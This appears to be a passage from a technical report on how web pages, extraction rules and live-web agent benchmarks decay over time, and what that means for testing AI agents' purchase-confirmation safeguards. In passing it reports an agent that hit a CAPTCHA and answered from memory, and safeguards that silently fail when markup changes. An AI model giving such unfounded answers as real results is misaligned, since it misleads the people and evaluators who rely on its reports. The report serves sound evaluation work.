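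$$\frac{0.30 - 0.115}{1 - 0.115} \approx 0.21.$$

The half-life rises from 1.9 months to 3.0. A tester can measure the correction cheaply by fetching every page twice at the start.

But some simultaneous differences matter for a safeguard. Online shops run experiments that show some customers a new version of a page and others the old one. If our shop shows a "Buy now" button to only half its customers, two people's agents can meet different purchase steps at the same moment. A tester who runs the shoe errand twenty times from one account might see only one version. The result would then be unreliable for half the customers on the day of the test, and the correction above would treat the difference as noise.

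Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, ran a much larger test of nearly simultaneous visits. Five Firefox browsers started each site at the same time. Two had identical settings. The others used an older version, ran without a visible window, or did not imitate a user's key presses. For the 200,798 pages that all five loaded, the researchers listed everything each page requested, such as scripts, images and embedded frames. They ignored the parts of addresses that often hold session codes, so the same script would not count as two different items.

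Only 52% of the items appeared in all five visits, and 24% appeared in just one. The 48% that Demir and colleagues describe as varying between two browser setups is the share missing from at least one of the five visits. Pairs of visits were more alike, with an average overlap of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation comes from differences in setup, since many pages load more content when a user scrolls. But the two browsers with identical settings also got different results. Items from the site's own servers overlapped more (0.88) than items from other companies' servers (0.76), which suggests that advertising and tracking services cause much of the variation.

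A total can change less than the individual items it counts. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a second crawl of the same addresses after seven days found 95% as many trackers per page as the first. For repeat crawls 9 to 14 days apart, most with a changed browser setup, the figure was between 93% and 100%.

### The change curve

Adar and colleagues drew a change curve for each page to show whether it was gradually being replaced or the same part kept changing. An average time between changes can't distinguish these cases. They calculated the Dice score between one version of the page and later versions, then plotted it against the hours between them. The curve typically falls at first and then levels off.

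Suppose the shop's home page has 300 words, of which 180 are fixed and 120 belong to ten special offers. Each offer stays up for three days, and the shop replaces one every 7.2 hours. After one day a third of the offers are new, so the score is about 0.87. After three days all ten have been replaced and the score is 0.60. It stays there because only the 180 fixed words still match.

The researchers fitted two straight lines to such a curve, one for the fall and one for the flatter part. The lines meet at the knot point, which is at 72 hours and a score of 0.60 for this home page. The time at the knot point is how long the changing content takes to be replaced, and the score there is roughly the share of the page that is stable. A page that someone gradually rewrites from top to bottom has no clear knot point, because its score keeps falling.

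The exponential survival formula predicts that the score will keep falling toward zero. That prediction would be badly wrong for the shop's home page after the first three days.

For a safeguard test, the slope after the knot is more useful than the fall before it. Navigation, button labels and the wording of the order form are probably in the stable part of the page, so a steady decline after the knot would be a reason to retest. Five weeks is a short time to measure that slope, though. Unlike gradual changes, a redesign would cause a sudden drop in the score, but averaging over several reference versions would smooth that drop into a gentle decline.

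### Changes in the DOM

A page's words can stay the same while its markup changes, so Adar and colleagues also compared the DOM across versions. One measure of such changes is element survival, the share of elements in one version that a program can still find in a later one. The program needs a rule for deciding whether two elements are the same. If it matches elements by their position in the tree, a banner inserted above the "Pay" button can make the button look new. Matching by content avoids this problem but fails to recognize the button if its label changes.

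Comparing structure and content let the researchers distinguish the stable parts of each page from the changing ones. But an average survival rate would be little help in telling whether a particular button survived. If 20 of a checkout page's 1,000 elements disappear, the survival rate is 98% whether or not the payment button is among the 20.

Dontcheva, Drucker and colleagues (2007), in *Changes in Webpage Structure over Time*, tracked structural changes on about 12,000 pages from 20 sites for five months. Structure changed very little on sites with few visitors, and mostly in minor ways on busy ones. Some busy sites, though, changed drastically about once every couple of months.

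If those drastic changes came at a constant rate, λ would be about 0.5 a month and the half-life about six weeks, the same as for the 15 fast-changing shops in the earlier example. This rate is rough, because such a site would go through only two or three drastic changes in five months and 20 sites are a small sample. Judging by this rate and the 123-hour average from the hourly crawl, drastic structural changes are perhaps a twelfth as frequent as changes of any kind, even on the sites that restructure most.

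### Pages built by scripts

In 2007 most pages arrived from the server with their text already in the HTML. Scripts now build much more of the page in the browser. *HTTP Archive 2025 Web Almanac* reports that the median mobile home page grew from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to 2,362 in July 2025, with 697 kilobytes of JavaScript.

*UA-Radar* (2023) shows that scripts can introduce differences between versions of a page. It compares pages loaded by ordinary browsers with the same pages loaded under a changed user agent, the text a browser uses to identify itself to a site. Before any scripts ran, the versions matched completely in HTML structure, HTML content, scripts and style sheets. After the scripts ran, the pages were less alike in HTML content and appearance. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, usually scored highest for similarity of HTML content, but its score dropped sharply on shopping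 sites.

A crawler that saves HTML without running scripts would have recorded no difference between those versions. It could also miss a new checkout that a script builds in the browser, so its measured rate of change may be too low for today's pages. A crawler that runs scripts records the new checkout, but it also records the advertisements and trackers that differed between Demir and colleagues' visits. The 2007 figures are probably still a fair guide to which kinds of page change their text most often, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the DOM changes today.

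Some parts of a page are still usually in the HTML the server sends, not added later by scripts. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) looked at canonical tags, which tell search engines which of several similar addresses is the main one. On desktop pages, 64.4% had the tag in the server's HTML and 66.0% had it after scripts had run. Search engines find the tag most reliably in the original HTML, which gives site owners a reason to put it there that doesn't apply to a "Pay" button.

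HTTP Archive also notes that scripts from other companies often insert iframes (pages embedded within a page) after the main page has loaded. In Demir and colleagues' data, pages with iframes varied more between visits than those without. Shops often take card details in an iframe supplied by a payment company, so the part of the checkout where the agent pays can change without the shop's developers editing anything.

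## How long rules tied to page markup keep working

Price-comparison sites and other companies that collect data from web pages have to repair extraction rules that stop working. Published figures for how long these rules last imply half-lives from about five weeks to several years, depending on how the rule is written and where it is used.

### Two rules for the same price

Suppose the product page for the running shoes contains a delivery banner and, below it, a list of details:

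```html
<body>
  <div>Free delivery this week</div>
  <div>
    <dl>
      <dt>Price</dt> <dd>$75</dd>
      <dt>Color</dt> <dd>Blue</dd>
    </dl>
  </div>
</body>
```

Developers often write extraction rules in XPath, a language for addressing elements in a page's tree. One rule for the price counts positions from the top of the page:

`/html/body/div[2]/dl/dd[1]`

It goes into the body, takes the second block, then the list inside it, then the first value in the list. Another rule is anchored on the label:

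`//dt[.="Price"]/following-sibling::dd[1]`

It finds a term anywhere on the page whose text is exactly "Price" and takes the value after it. Both rules return $75 today, but they break under different edits:

| The shop's edit | Position rule | Label rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the price to $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Removes the delivery banner | nothing | $75 |
| Wraps the list in one more block | nothing | $75 |
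| Adds a "Brand" entry above the price | the brand | $75 |
| Adds a block above the details with a similar shoe and its price | the other shoe's price | both prices |
| Changes "Price" to "Our price" | $75 | nothing |
| Rebuilds the list as a table | nothing | nothing |

A rule that finds an item by its label keeps working through most layout changes, and a rule that finds it by position keeps working when the wording changes. Cooper (2010), in *Automatic Repair and Recovery for Omnibase*, tested this on copies of movie pages from the film database IMDb. The scripts belonged to an MIT question-answering system that read data from over 80 online sources, and they located some items by their headings. Changing the heading "Director:" from bold to italic didn't break such a script, but rewording it to "Directed by" did.

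She also points out that after a redesign a script may match and return the wrong item. In the table, the position rule does this twice. When a rule returns nothing, the developer at least has a sign that something is wrong.

### A half-life of 35 days

*Optimal Schemes for Robust Web Extraction* (Parameswaran, Dalvi and colleagues, 2011) gives the most widely applicable figure for rule lifetimes. It reports that rules learned without regard to whether they would survive page changes lasted two months on average, and that 1 in 50 broke each day. Several of the researchers worked at Yahoo, which ran a large system for extracting data from websites.

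The daily figure gives a breakage rate of λ = 0.02 a day, which means a rule lasts 1/0.02 = 50 days on average and the half-life is 0.693/0.02, or about 35 days. The two-month average gives a λ of about 0.017 and a half-life of 42 days. At the faster rate, 45% of the rules would be broken after a month. These half-lives are close to the six-week half-life for drastic restructuring on the busy sites that Dontcheva and colleagues tracked, although the two studies measured different things.

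The evidence behind the Yahoo figure is thin. Parameswaran and colleagues give the figure in one sentence of their introduction and attribute it to their own experience. They don't say how many rules or sites it covers, what period or kind of data it covers, or how anyone determined that a rule had broken. They also use the figure to show why their proposed remedy for breakage is needed.

The two-month average may also describe frequently changing sites better than typical ones. If Yahoo replaced each broken rule and averaged the lifetimes of all the rules, a site whose rules lasted a week would add about 50 lifetimes a year to the average, while a site whose rules lasted a year would add one. Rules on a typical site could then last much longer than two months.

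### Rules that lasted for years

Furche, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Robust and Noise Resistant Wrapper Induction*, measured rule lifetimes directly and found much longer ones. They followed over 100 popular pages from more than 50 sites through the Internet Archive from January 2008 to December 2013, with one snapshot about every 20 days. Their software wrote a rule from the first snapshot, and they applied it to each later one until it stopped returning the right elements. These elements included search boxes, menu entries, "next" links and headlines.

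The software favors short rules that use meaningful parts of the markup over rules that count positions. These parts include an element's id, its class (a name developers give to a group of elements, usually for styling) and fixed labels.

Of Furche and colleagues' 53 rules that each selected a single element, 6 failed within 100 days, 27 lasted between 100 and 400 days, and 20 lasted longer. At Yahoo's rate, only about 13% would have lasted 100 days, but 89% did. About 3 in 10,000 would have lasted 400 days, but 38% did. Another 50 rules each selected a list of elements, such as the latest news items. These lasted 815 days on average, with a median of 568.

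The failure rate of the single-element rules rose from about 0.12% a day in the first 100 days to 0.28% a day in the next 300, probably because many sites redesign every year or so. A mixture of stable and unstable sites would instead make the rate fall, because rules on the unstable sites fail early. After about 1,500 days the pattern changed again, and Furche and colleagues suggest that the rules still working by then were on sites that never changed significantly.

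They also checked by hand why the rules stopped working. Of the 50 list rules, 21 ended because the site had removed the list, 10 ended because of faulty archive copies, and 6 were still working at the end of the study. The other 13 broke while the page still held the data. The 50 rules lasted 815 days on average, or 40,750 days in total, so 13 breaks give a break rate of λ = 0.00032 a day and a half-life of about six years.

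That calculation is partly fair for a checkout, because a site may drop a list of headlines but a shop still needs a way to take payment. It is still too optimistic, because the lists often disappeared in a complete redesign that would probably have broken the rule anyway. The half-life of a well-anchored rule on these pages is therefore between the observed median of 19 months and six years.

Part of the difference from Yahoo comes from the pages. Furche and colleagues found that the full path from the top of the page to the target changed an average of 4.1 times while each rule was in use. Each change would have broken a rule like the position rule above. On IMDb and ESPN, the two sites they examined by hand, the most common cause of these changes was a block moving up or down by one place.

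For the list rules, 4.1 changes in 815 days works out to about one every 200 days, which implies a half-life of about four and a half months for a full path. That is about four times Yahoo's 35 days, even though a full path is a fragile kind of rule. One possible reason is that well-known pages had steadier markup than the sites in Yahoo's system. The 20-day gaps between snapshots also hide some changes, as the gaps between weekly crawls did.

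### Predicting which rule will last

A developer with several rules for finding the same price on a page may want to predict which will keep working longest. In *Robust web extraction*, Dalvi, Bohannon and Sha (2009) model a page's changes as random edits to its tree of elements. Each edit deletes an element, inserts one, or changes an element's type, for example from a list to a table. They estimate the probabilities of these edits from archived snapshots of real pages.

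Parameswaran and colleagues model page changes as a random process that works through the page's tree of elements from the bottom up. The process deletes each element with a probability that depends on the element's type, and may change the type of an element it keeps. It may then insert one or more new elements above. Many different series of edits can turn one version of a page into the next, and the model gives their total probability. A rule's robustness is the probability that it still returns the right element on a future version generated by the model.

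Suppose the shop's archived pages show that in an average month there is a 10% chance of a block appearing or disappearing above the details, a 5% chance of a new entry above the price, and a 5% chance of an extra block around the list. If these happen independently, the position rule survives the month with probability

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81,$$

and its half-life is a little over three months. None of these edits affects the label rule. If the only danger to that rule is a 2% monthly chance that the developers rebuild the list, its half-life is almost three years. The developer can rank the two rules without waiting for either to break. Yahoo's *Robust wrappers for web extraction*, a patent, covers the same procedure of learning from a page's history, scoring the candidates and choosing one with the desired robustness.

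Parameswaran and colleagues extended the approach by storing the whole old page, with the target marked, and working out where the target most probably is on the new page. Suppose a page shows five identical boxes in a row, with the price in the second, and one of the other four disappears. Three of those four were after the price. If each was equally likely to go, there is a 75% chance that the price is still in the second box, so the best rule is to keep reading that box.

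Dalvi and colleagues tested these methods on archived pages from IMDb, CNN's stock listings and Wikipedia, with about ten pages per site and usually several hundred versions of each. On IMDb, a rule that used the full path from the top of the page's markup failed on the next archived version about 15% of the time. A rule chosen by their method failed about 5% of the time, and comparing whole pages failed less than 1% of the time. The time between archived versions varies, so these percentages can't be converted into days. But the gaps are the same for every method, so the chosen rule's half-life should be about three times that of the full path on these pages.

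In the basic version of their method, Parameswaran and colleagues replace all the text on the page with a placeholder, so the method can't predict a change from "Price" to "Our price". They also assume that the site never deletes the target, but in the archive study, removal of the target was the most common reason a rule ended.

Furche and colleagues argue that long-lasting rules don't require learning how a site tends to change, because their fixed preferences do about as well. They repeated Dalvi and colleagues' test on director names from IMDb, using 15 snapshots taken two months apart, and counted how often a rule written on one snapshot still worked on the next. Their rules worked 100%, 86% and 86% of the time in three periods, compared with the 86% Dalvi and colleagues reported. The test is too small to settle the argument, because 15 snapshots allow only 14 comparisons. For a single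 page, the difference between 86% and 100% would be two failures.

The fixed preferences were also sometimes wrong. They rank an element's id well above its class, but on CNN's site a rule based on an id lasted 241 days, while a hand-written one based on a class lasted 681. At one site, their top-ranked rule for a list lasted 339 days, until the class it relied on disappeared, while a hand-written rule that used the word "Hit" lasted 622. Based on cases like this, Furche and colleagues suggest that rules tied to visible text may last longer than rules tied to attributes. A safeguard that depends on the words "Place order" might therefore outlast one that depends on the button's id.

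### Longer spans and general-purpose extractors

Some tools find an article's main text using general cues, such as the ratio of text to HTML tags, instead of site-specific rules. Developers had expected these tools to be less sensitive to redesigns. Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Web Content Extraction* by running extractors published between 2001 and 2015 on 1,000 pages from ten news and magazine sites and comparing the output with article text marked by hand. The sample had 25 pages per site from each of the years 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015.

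The accuracy of Body Text Extractor, a tool from 2001, fell steadily, from 83% on pages from 2000 to 72% on pages from 2005, 54% on those from 2010 and 44% on those from 2015. On the 2015 pages it still found 85% of the article text, but only 21% of what it returned was article text. Returning every word on the page would have given 20%, so the tool was barely separating article text from the rest. The default version of Boilerpipe, a tool from 2010, stayed accurate, scoring 92% on the oldest pages and 94% on the newest, but the share of article text it found fell from 86% to 69%.

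Weninger and colleagues also tried RoadRunner, a program that learns a site's page template from sample pages. It worked on the pages it had learned from but did very poorly on pages from five years later. Their conclusion that five years is too long for any extraction rule is too strong, since ten of Furche and colleagues' rules still worked after six years. Those rules may have lasted longer because they depend on less of the page. For example, the rule "the input field named q", which found IMDb's search box throughout the six years, depends on one attribute of one element, whereas RoadRunner models the template of a whole page.

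All these tools read only the HTML the server sent, so part of their decline comes from scripts that load the text later. For many extractors, the most common last word extracted from *New York Times* articles was "loading...".

*LIVEWEB-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data extraction from live sites, paired HTML snapshots from the early 2010s with the same pages as they were in November 2025. It kept only pages where the value to be extracted was unchanged, which left ten pages from each of ten sites. Because the value is the same in both versions, any loss of performance must come from how the page presents it.

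Language models then wrote extraction rules for both versions. Yang and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) and recall (the share of wanted values found) into a score out of 100. For three methods that work from the HTML, the average score on the 2025 pages was 15 points lower with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17 points lower with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, both models from 2024. Yang and colleagues' own method, which first uses screenshots to find the right region of the page, scored 8 points lower with GPT-4o and 9 points lower with Qwen.

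Almost all of the loss was in recall. With GPT-4o, one of the HTML methods kept a precision of 99% on the new pages while its recall fell from 91% to 77%. The rules rarely returned a wrong value but often missed the right one. A safeguard that fails this way will miss payment buttons more often than it raises false alarms.

The benchmark doesn't give a half-life for rules, though. The models apparently wrote new rules for each version, so the loss measures how much harder it is to write rules for today's markup, not how long a rule written in 2012 would have lasted.

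### One site, several half-lives

Wells Fargo's website gives the clearest example of how much a rule's wording affects how long it lasts. Furche and colleagues compared several rules for selecting the same image there. A rule that took the first image with the class "adv" lasted 300 days, and one that took an image with that class inside a particular block lasted 456 days. A third rule was almost identical to the second but required only that the class contain "adv". It lasted 1,999 days, almost seven times as long as the first, and broke when the site renamed the attributes.

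A lifetime therefore belongs to a rule and a site together. Neither a site's rate of change nor the share of its DOM elements that survive gives the lifetime of a rule, because a rule can depend on one attribute or on the position of every block above its target. The estimates so far, converted to half-lives on the assumption of a constant rate except where there is a median, are as follows:

| Rules and pages | Evidence | Half-life |
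|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's rules, learned without regard to robustness | 1 in 50 breaks each day | 35 days |
| Full paths from the top, on Furche and colleagues' list pages | about one break every 200 days | 4.5 months |
| Rules from Dalvi and colleagues' model, for directors on IMDb | 86% still work at the next two-month snapshot | 9 months |
| Furche and colleagues' rules for one element | 20 of 53 work after 400 days | 9 months |
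| Their rules for lists | median life | 19 months |
| The same list rules, leaving out removed lists and archive faults | 13 breaks in 40,750 days | 6 years |

The second and fifth rows come from the same pages over the same period, so anyone who reports a half-life for a site's markup needs to specify the kind of rule it applies to.

A single site can also have several templates at once. At most of the ten sites Weninger and colleagues sampled, 90% to 95% of the pages were similar enough to learn one template from, but at two sites only about half were. If a shop rebuilt its product pages one year and its checkout the next, a rule for the price would break a year before a rule for the "Pay" button.

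### Locating the payment button by its markup

Suppose a safeguard uses the rule `//button[@id="place-order"]` to recognize a consequential step and makes the agent ask before clicking. If the site's developers later rename the id to "order-submit", the rule will match nothing and the agent can place the order without asking. Furche and colleagues record several similar renamings, including "searchInputArea" becoming "searchArea".

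The same edit affects a test script differently. A script that uses the rule to find the button will usually stop with an error, and the tester will have to spend time repairing it. A script that counts a run as a pass if no unapproved order went through is more dangerous, because when it can't find the button, no order goes through and the safeguard appears to have worked. A script should therefore record separately whether the agent reached the button.

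Repairs could take a lot of time. If a tester keeps scripts for 50 shops, with one rule each, and the rules break at Yahoo's rate, about one script a day will need repair. If the rules last as long as Furche and colleagues' list rules, which had a half-life of 19 months, about one script will need repair every 16 days.

Detecting a broken safeguard is harder, because most pages have no payment button and a rule that finds nothing is usually right. Cooper ran into this problem when she added email alerts for failed scripts. Many of the alerts concerned items that a page could legitimately lack, such as the awards section for a film that had won none, and she often found it too difficult to tell these alerts from ones caused by broken scripts. Context can help a safeguard tell the difference. If the cart contains items and the address contains "checkout", a missing button is suspicious, and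 the safeguard can make the agent ask the user before any further click, though some of these questions will be unnecessary.

Using several rules at once also helps. Parameswaran and colleagues mention taking a majority vote among different XPaths for the same item, so that extraction fails only if more than half of them fail. A safeguard can be stricter and ask for confirmation whenever any one rule matches. If three rules each had a 10% chance of breaking before the next test, all three would fail only once in a thousand times if they broke independently, but real rules don't. In 17 of Furche and colleagues' roughly 100 cases, a hand-written rule and a machine-written one stopped working at the same time. For the single-element rules, this typically happened during a redesign of the whole site, so extra rules protect mainly against small edits.

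Parameswaran and colleagues' method compares old and new pages and gives each result a confidence, the probability that it has found the right element. They propose sending pages with low confidence to a person. A tester could also save each checkout page on the day of the test, compare it with a fresh copy later, and rerun the safeguard evaluation where confidence in the button's location has dropped.

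A half-life of 35 days is probably too pessimistic for a safeguard that reads the words on a page or looks at a screenshot. But a rule's lifetime can also be too optimistic a measure. If a shop adds a "Buy now" button that bypasses the checkout, the rule for "Place order" still works on the old page, and an archive study would count it as still working.

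## How live-web task sets for agents lose their tasks

An agent can often cope with changes that break an extraction rule, so it matters more whether a task written for a site a year or two ago can still be done there. Researchers have counted the lost tasks in several live-web task sets. The half-lives calculated from those counts range from under a year to more than a century, mostly because the teams differed in what they counted as a loss.

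### Mind2Web after one year and after two

Mind2Web, a dataset from 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks, and the dataset stores each one with copies of the pages and the steps a person took to complete it. The copies never change, so researchers can still test agents on them. Two teams later tried samples of the tasks on the live sites to see which still worked.

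In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) checked Mind2Web tasks against the live sites about a year after the dataset came out. They excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, then took 601 tasks at random from the training data and 179 from the test data. Of these 780 tasks, 96 (12%) had completely expired because the sites had changed their content or how they worked. The researchers dropped another 142 that were ambiguous or had no milestones an evaluator could check. The remaining 542 became the live-web task set Mind2Web-Live.

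Losing 96 of 780 tasks gives a decay rate (λ) of 0.131 a year and a half-life of 5.3 years. If Pan and colleagues never established whether the 142 dropped tasks had expired, those tasks should be excluded, leaving a base of 638. The loss is then 15% and the half-life 4.3 years.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) published a second count in *An Illusion of Progress?* in April 2025, about 22 months after Mind2Web's release. They found that 47% of 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks were invalid or had outdated reference paths. They call a task invalid if an agent can no longer complete it, for example because the site has removed a feature the task needs. The reference path, which is the series of steps the original annotator took, can become outdated while the task is still possible by another route. This count gives a λ of 0.029 a month and a half-life of two years.

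Both half-lives count from the release date, but the annotators must have recorded the tasks earlier. If they recorded them six months before the release, the half-lives become 7.9 years and 2.5 years.

### Eighteen repairs in three months

After building Mind2Web-Live, Pan and colleagues kept checking that its tasks still worked. For each task, they had recorded every action, along with the element's path in the markup, its value and its screen position. Their software replays these recordings on the live sites, matches each recorded element to one on the current page, and reports the steps that fail. A person then checks and repairs the task, which takes about half as much work as creating it.

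In three months, 7 tasks expired and the recorded path changed for another 11. Pan and colleagues deleted the expired tasks and re-recorded the other 11.

The half-life depends on how many tasks Pan and colleagues monitored, which they don't state. They write that they tracked "the data in Mind2Web-Live", their name for all 542 tasks. They probably monitored the full set, because they consistently write "test set" when they mean the subset of 104 tasks. Other researchers differ on the size of Mind2Web-Live. Xue and colleagues describe it as having only around 100 tasks, while *PersonaTrail* lists it with 542.

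| Count | Loss | Period | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web tasks completely expired | 96 of 780 | 1 year | 5.3 years |
| Mind2Web tasks invalid or with an outdated path | 47% of 650 | 22 months | 2.0 years |
| Mind2Web-Live tasks expired | 7 of 542 | 3 months | 13 years |
| Mind2Web-Live tasks expired or with a changed path | 18 of 542 | 3 months | 5.1 years |
| The same, if the base is the test set | 18 of 104 | 3 months | 11 months |

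The fourth row is based on only 18 events, so chance alone could put its figure anywhere between about three and nine years. The third row should also be more favorable than the first, because the tasks in Mind2Web-Live had already lasted a year on the live web. Tasks on sites that change quickly had probably been lost before the monitoring began.

Even so, the recordings lasted far longer than Yahoo's extraction rules, of which 1 in 50 broke each day. A Mind2Web-Live task has about eight steps, so if each step had depended on a rule that fragile, a recording would have lasted about six days on average. If the base is 542, about 97% of the recordings lasted three months. Matching each element by several clues seems to tolerate most markup changes, so a tester who replays a recorded checkout may be able to spend much less time on repairs by using a similar method.

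### Why one count is 12% and the other 47%

The later count covers almost twice as much time, but this explains only part of the difference. At Pan and colleagues' rate, 21% of the tasks would have expired after 22 months. Sampling error can't explain the rest, since it is only a few percentage points for samples this large.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different definitions of a lost task. Suppose the shop moves its size menu from the product page to the cart. An agent can still buy the running shoes, so Pan and colleagues would not call the task expired. Xue and colleagues would count it because the reference path is outdated. The repairs to Mind2Web-Live give a rough estimate of the effect. For every 7 tasks that expired, 18 either expired or had a changed path, 2.6 times as many. Multiplying the expiry rate by 2.6 gives a predicted loss of 46% after 22 months, almost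 exactly what Xue and colleagues found.

The match is partly luck. The ratio comes from only 18 tasks, and the prediction accounts for all the losses without any from date-bound tasks, although Xue and colleagues don't mention excluding those. The repair rate also gives a different prediction. If it had continued for 22 months, 22% of the tasks would have been affected on the base of 542, or 75% on the base of 104.

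The count that includes outdated paths is more useful for a safeguard test. When a task's path has changed, the agent meets different pages or controls, and any of these could affect whether it asks before spending money. The two-year half-life from this count is too short to apply directly, because a path can also change when a site renames a menu far from the checkout. But the five-year half-life for completely expired tasks is too long, because it leaves out every redesigned workflow that still leads to the same result.

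Researchers who keep using the stored copies avoid these losses, but their results may describe the current web less well. Pan and colleagues ran 40 tasks on both the copies and the live sites. On the copies, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web in 2023, completed 4 tasks, GPT-4 completed 2 and GPT-3.5 completed 1. On the live sites, MindAct completed 3 and the other two completed 4 each. They conclude that competence on static pages doesn't necessarily carry over to live ones. That may be right, but the order of the models depends on differences of one to three tasks, and the two settings use different scoring.

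### WebVoyager and the meaning of "impossible"

WebVoyager appeared in January 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. According to Xue and colleagues, a language model wrote many of the tasks, starting from modified Mind2Web tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, so each team that uses it decides for itself which tasks no longer work.

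Developers testing agents on the same set of tasks have removed very different numbers of them. The developers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, Skyvern removed 8 as invalid, and Convergence removed 3. If each count covers about one year, the set's half-life would be 8, 55 or almost 150 years. Google removed an undisclosed number of "obsolete" tasks when it tested its Project Mariner agent, and OpenAI did the same with Operator.

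These teams were also reporting how well their own agents performed, and removing a task that the agent fails raises its score. Browser Use reported a success rate of 89% on the remaining 588 tasks. If the agent had failed all 55 removed tasks, it would have scored 81% on the full set. *Emergence WebVoyager* found that many of the 55 were only difficult. It also found that Skyvern had made many tasks easier instead of removing them. For example, Skyvern changed a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with five stars to ask for at least 4.5.

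*Back to Basics* gives the most detailed account of the losses. Its researchers reduced the 643 tasks to 536 in three steps:

- They began with a list of 595 tasks from two earlier projects, which had dropped 48 as impossible.
- They removed all 43 tasks on Cambridge Dictionary, because the site blocked their browser.
- They removed 16 tasks with outdated wording. One of the earlier projects had already updated the text of these tasks, but the researchers had run the original versions.

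They also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. The half-life depends on how many of these changes count as losses. Over the 33 months since WebVoyager appeared, and assuming that the 64 tasks are all among the 536 that remain, the figures are as follows:

| Counted as lost | Tasks | Share of 643 | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 48 | 7% | 25 years |
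| Also tasks with outdated wording | 64 | 10% | 18 years |
| Also tasks on the blocked site | 107 | 17% | 10 years |
| Also tasks that needed new dates | 171 | 27% | 6 years |

The 33 months in the first row is probably too long, because the earlier projects made their list before October 2026. The researchers also ran one of their agents on the full set, and the judging model accepted its work on 17 of the 107 removed tasks. Some of those verdicts may be mistakes, but other tasks among the 17 were probably still possible. The agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remained, so the removals raised its score by about nine points.

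The losses are also concentrated on a few sites. The 64 tasks that needed new dates are all on Booking.com and Google Flights, and another 43 were lost at once when Cambridge Dictionary decided to screen visitors. These three of the 15 sites account for at least 60% of the 171. Because one site's decision can remove many tasks, the losses were not independent, and a result from 15 sites is a poor estimate of the rate on any other 15.

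### Dates that pass

Over 75 WebVoyager tasks, about 12%, contain fixed dates. One asks for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to January 4, 2024, the same month the benchmark appeared. A hazard rate doesn't meaningfully describe such tasks, because each one stops working for every agent on a date that was predictable when the task was written.

Testers update the dates in different ways, which can affect the difficulty. The Agent-E team added eight months to each date, and *Back to Basics* added three years. On a site with a calendar that an agent must page through month by month, a date eight months away takes more clicks than one next week. *Emergence WebVoyager* replaces the fixed dates with placeholders, so that a stay in Bali always runs from 20 to 24 days after the test. The agent then needs about the same number of clicks in every run.

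Tasks that depend on the time of day are harder to fix this way. One WebVoyager task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now", so the right answer changes with the hour and the time zone. *Emergence WebVoyager* asks instead for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

A safeguard test for hotel bookings would need the same treatment, but one for the running shoes would not. In either case, a date passing doesn't make the earlier result less valid. If the agent asked for confirmation before booking a room for May, it will probably ask before booking one for September, as long as the booking page is the same.

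### Sites that turn agents away

Many websites try to detect and block automated visitors, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. WebVoyager's creators tried to leave out sites that used CAPTCHAs, but some of the sites they chose have since added them. *Emergence WebVoyager* names Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, where the checks appear intermittently.

*Back to Basics* describes two runs over the full set, in which 93% of the 86 attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting the site's check. On each of the other 14 sites, including Amazon, the share was at most 2.4%. The same site can evidently block one team and admit another, depending on the network, the browser and the number of requests.

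The researchers applied a written rule to Online-Mind2Web, the set of 300 tasks on 136 sites that Xue and colleagues built in 2025. They removed a site if at least half of the attempts on it, over two runs, ended with the agent reporting a block. Nine sites met the rule, which took out 20 tasks:

| Site | Tasks removed | Attempts that ended at a block |
|---|---|---|
| drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Google Shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 |
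| Target | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| CVS, Uniqlo, BoardGameGeek, Kaggle, SourceForge | 1 each | 2 of 2 each |
| phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 |

Four shopping sites (Google Shopping, Target, CVS and Uniqlo) account for 8 of the 20 lost tasks. The sample is small, but it suggests that blocking often affects the sites where purchase safeguards matter most. A tester who drops blocked sites would be left with shops that don't screen visitors, and their checkouts may differ from those of large retailers.

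The rule is clear, but each site's result depends on few attempts. With two fewer blocked attempts, drugs.com and its 8 tasks would have stayed in the set. Apartments.com stayed even though 5 of its 16 attempts were blocked. The researchers also found that checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address, so they waited two minutes between attempts on the same site. A tester who runs the shoe errand twenty times in quick succession could therefore cause the blocks that end the test.

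Xue and colleagues filtered out tasks on sites with strong bot protection when they built the set. The nine sites may have added or strengthened bot checks since then, or they may treat the two teams' networks differently. The count is consistent with either explanation, so converting it to a half-life would be misleading.

Location can affect access as well. Pan and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5-based agent on the same 104 tasks from servers in different countries. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. They don't explain the low British figure. Websites often vary their language, layout or cookie banners by the visitor's country. *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that many published results don't say where the agent ran. Two testers in different countries could therefore report different losses from the same task set on the same day.

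A blocked attempt can also look like a valid result. An early version of the agent in *WebFovea* hit a CAPTCHA and answered from memory, and an automatic check could have marked that answer correct. In a safeguard test, a block before checkout can produce the same false pass as a script that can't find the payment button.

Some teams count every CAPTCHA as a failure by the agent, while *Emergence WebVoyager* lets a person solve it and allows a retry when the cause of a failure is clearly external. In a safeguard test, the tester should record a run stopped by a CAPTCHA as blocked, because neither a pass nor a failure would be accurate.

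### Which losses matter for a safeguard test

A lost task and an outdated safeguard result are different things, and how closely they are related depends on the cause of the loss. The available figures divide roughly as follows:

| Cause | Evidence | Effect on an earlier safeguard result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates have passed | over 75 of 643 WebVoyager tasks | none, though the script needs new dates |
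| The site's data has changed | up to 13 of 100 reference answers in *WebFovea* | usually none |
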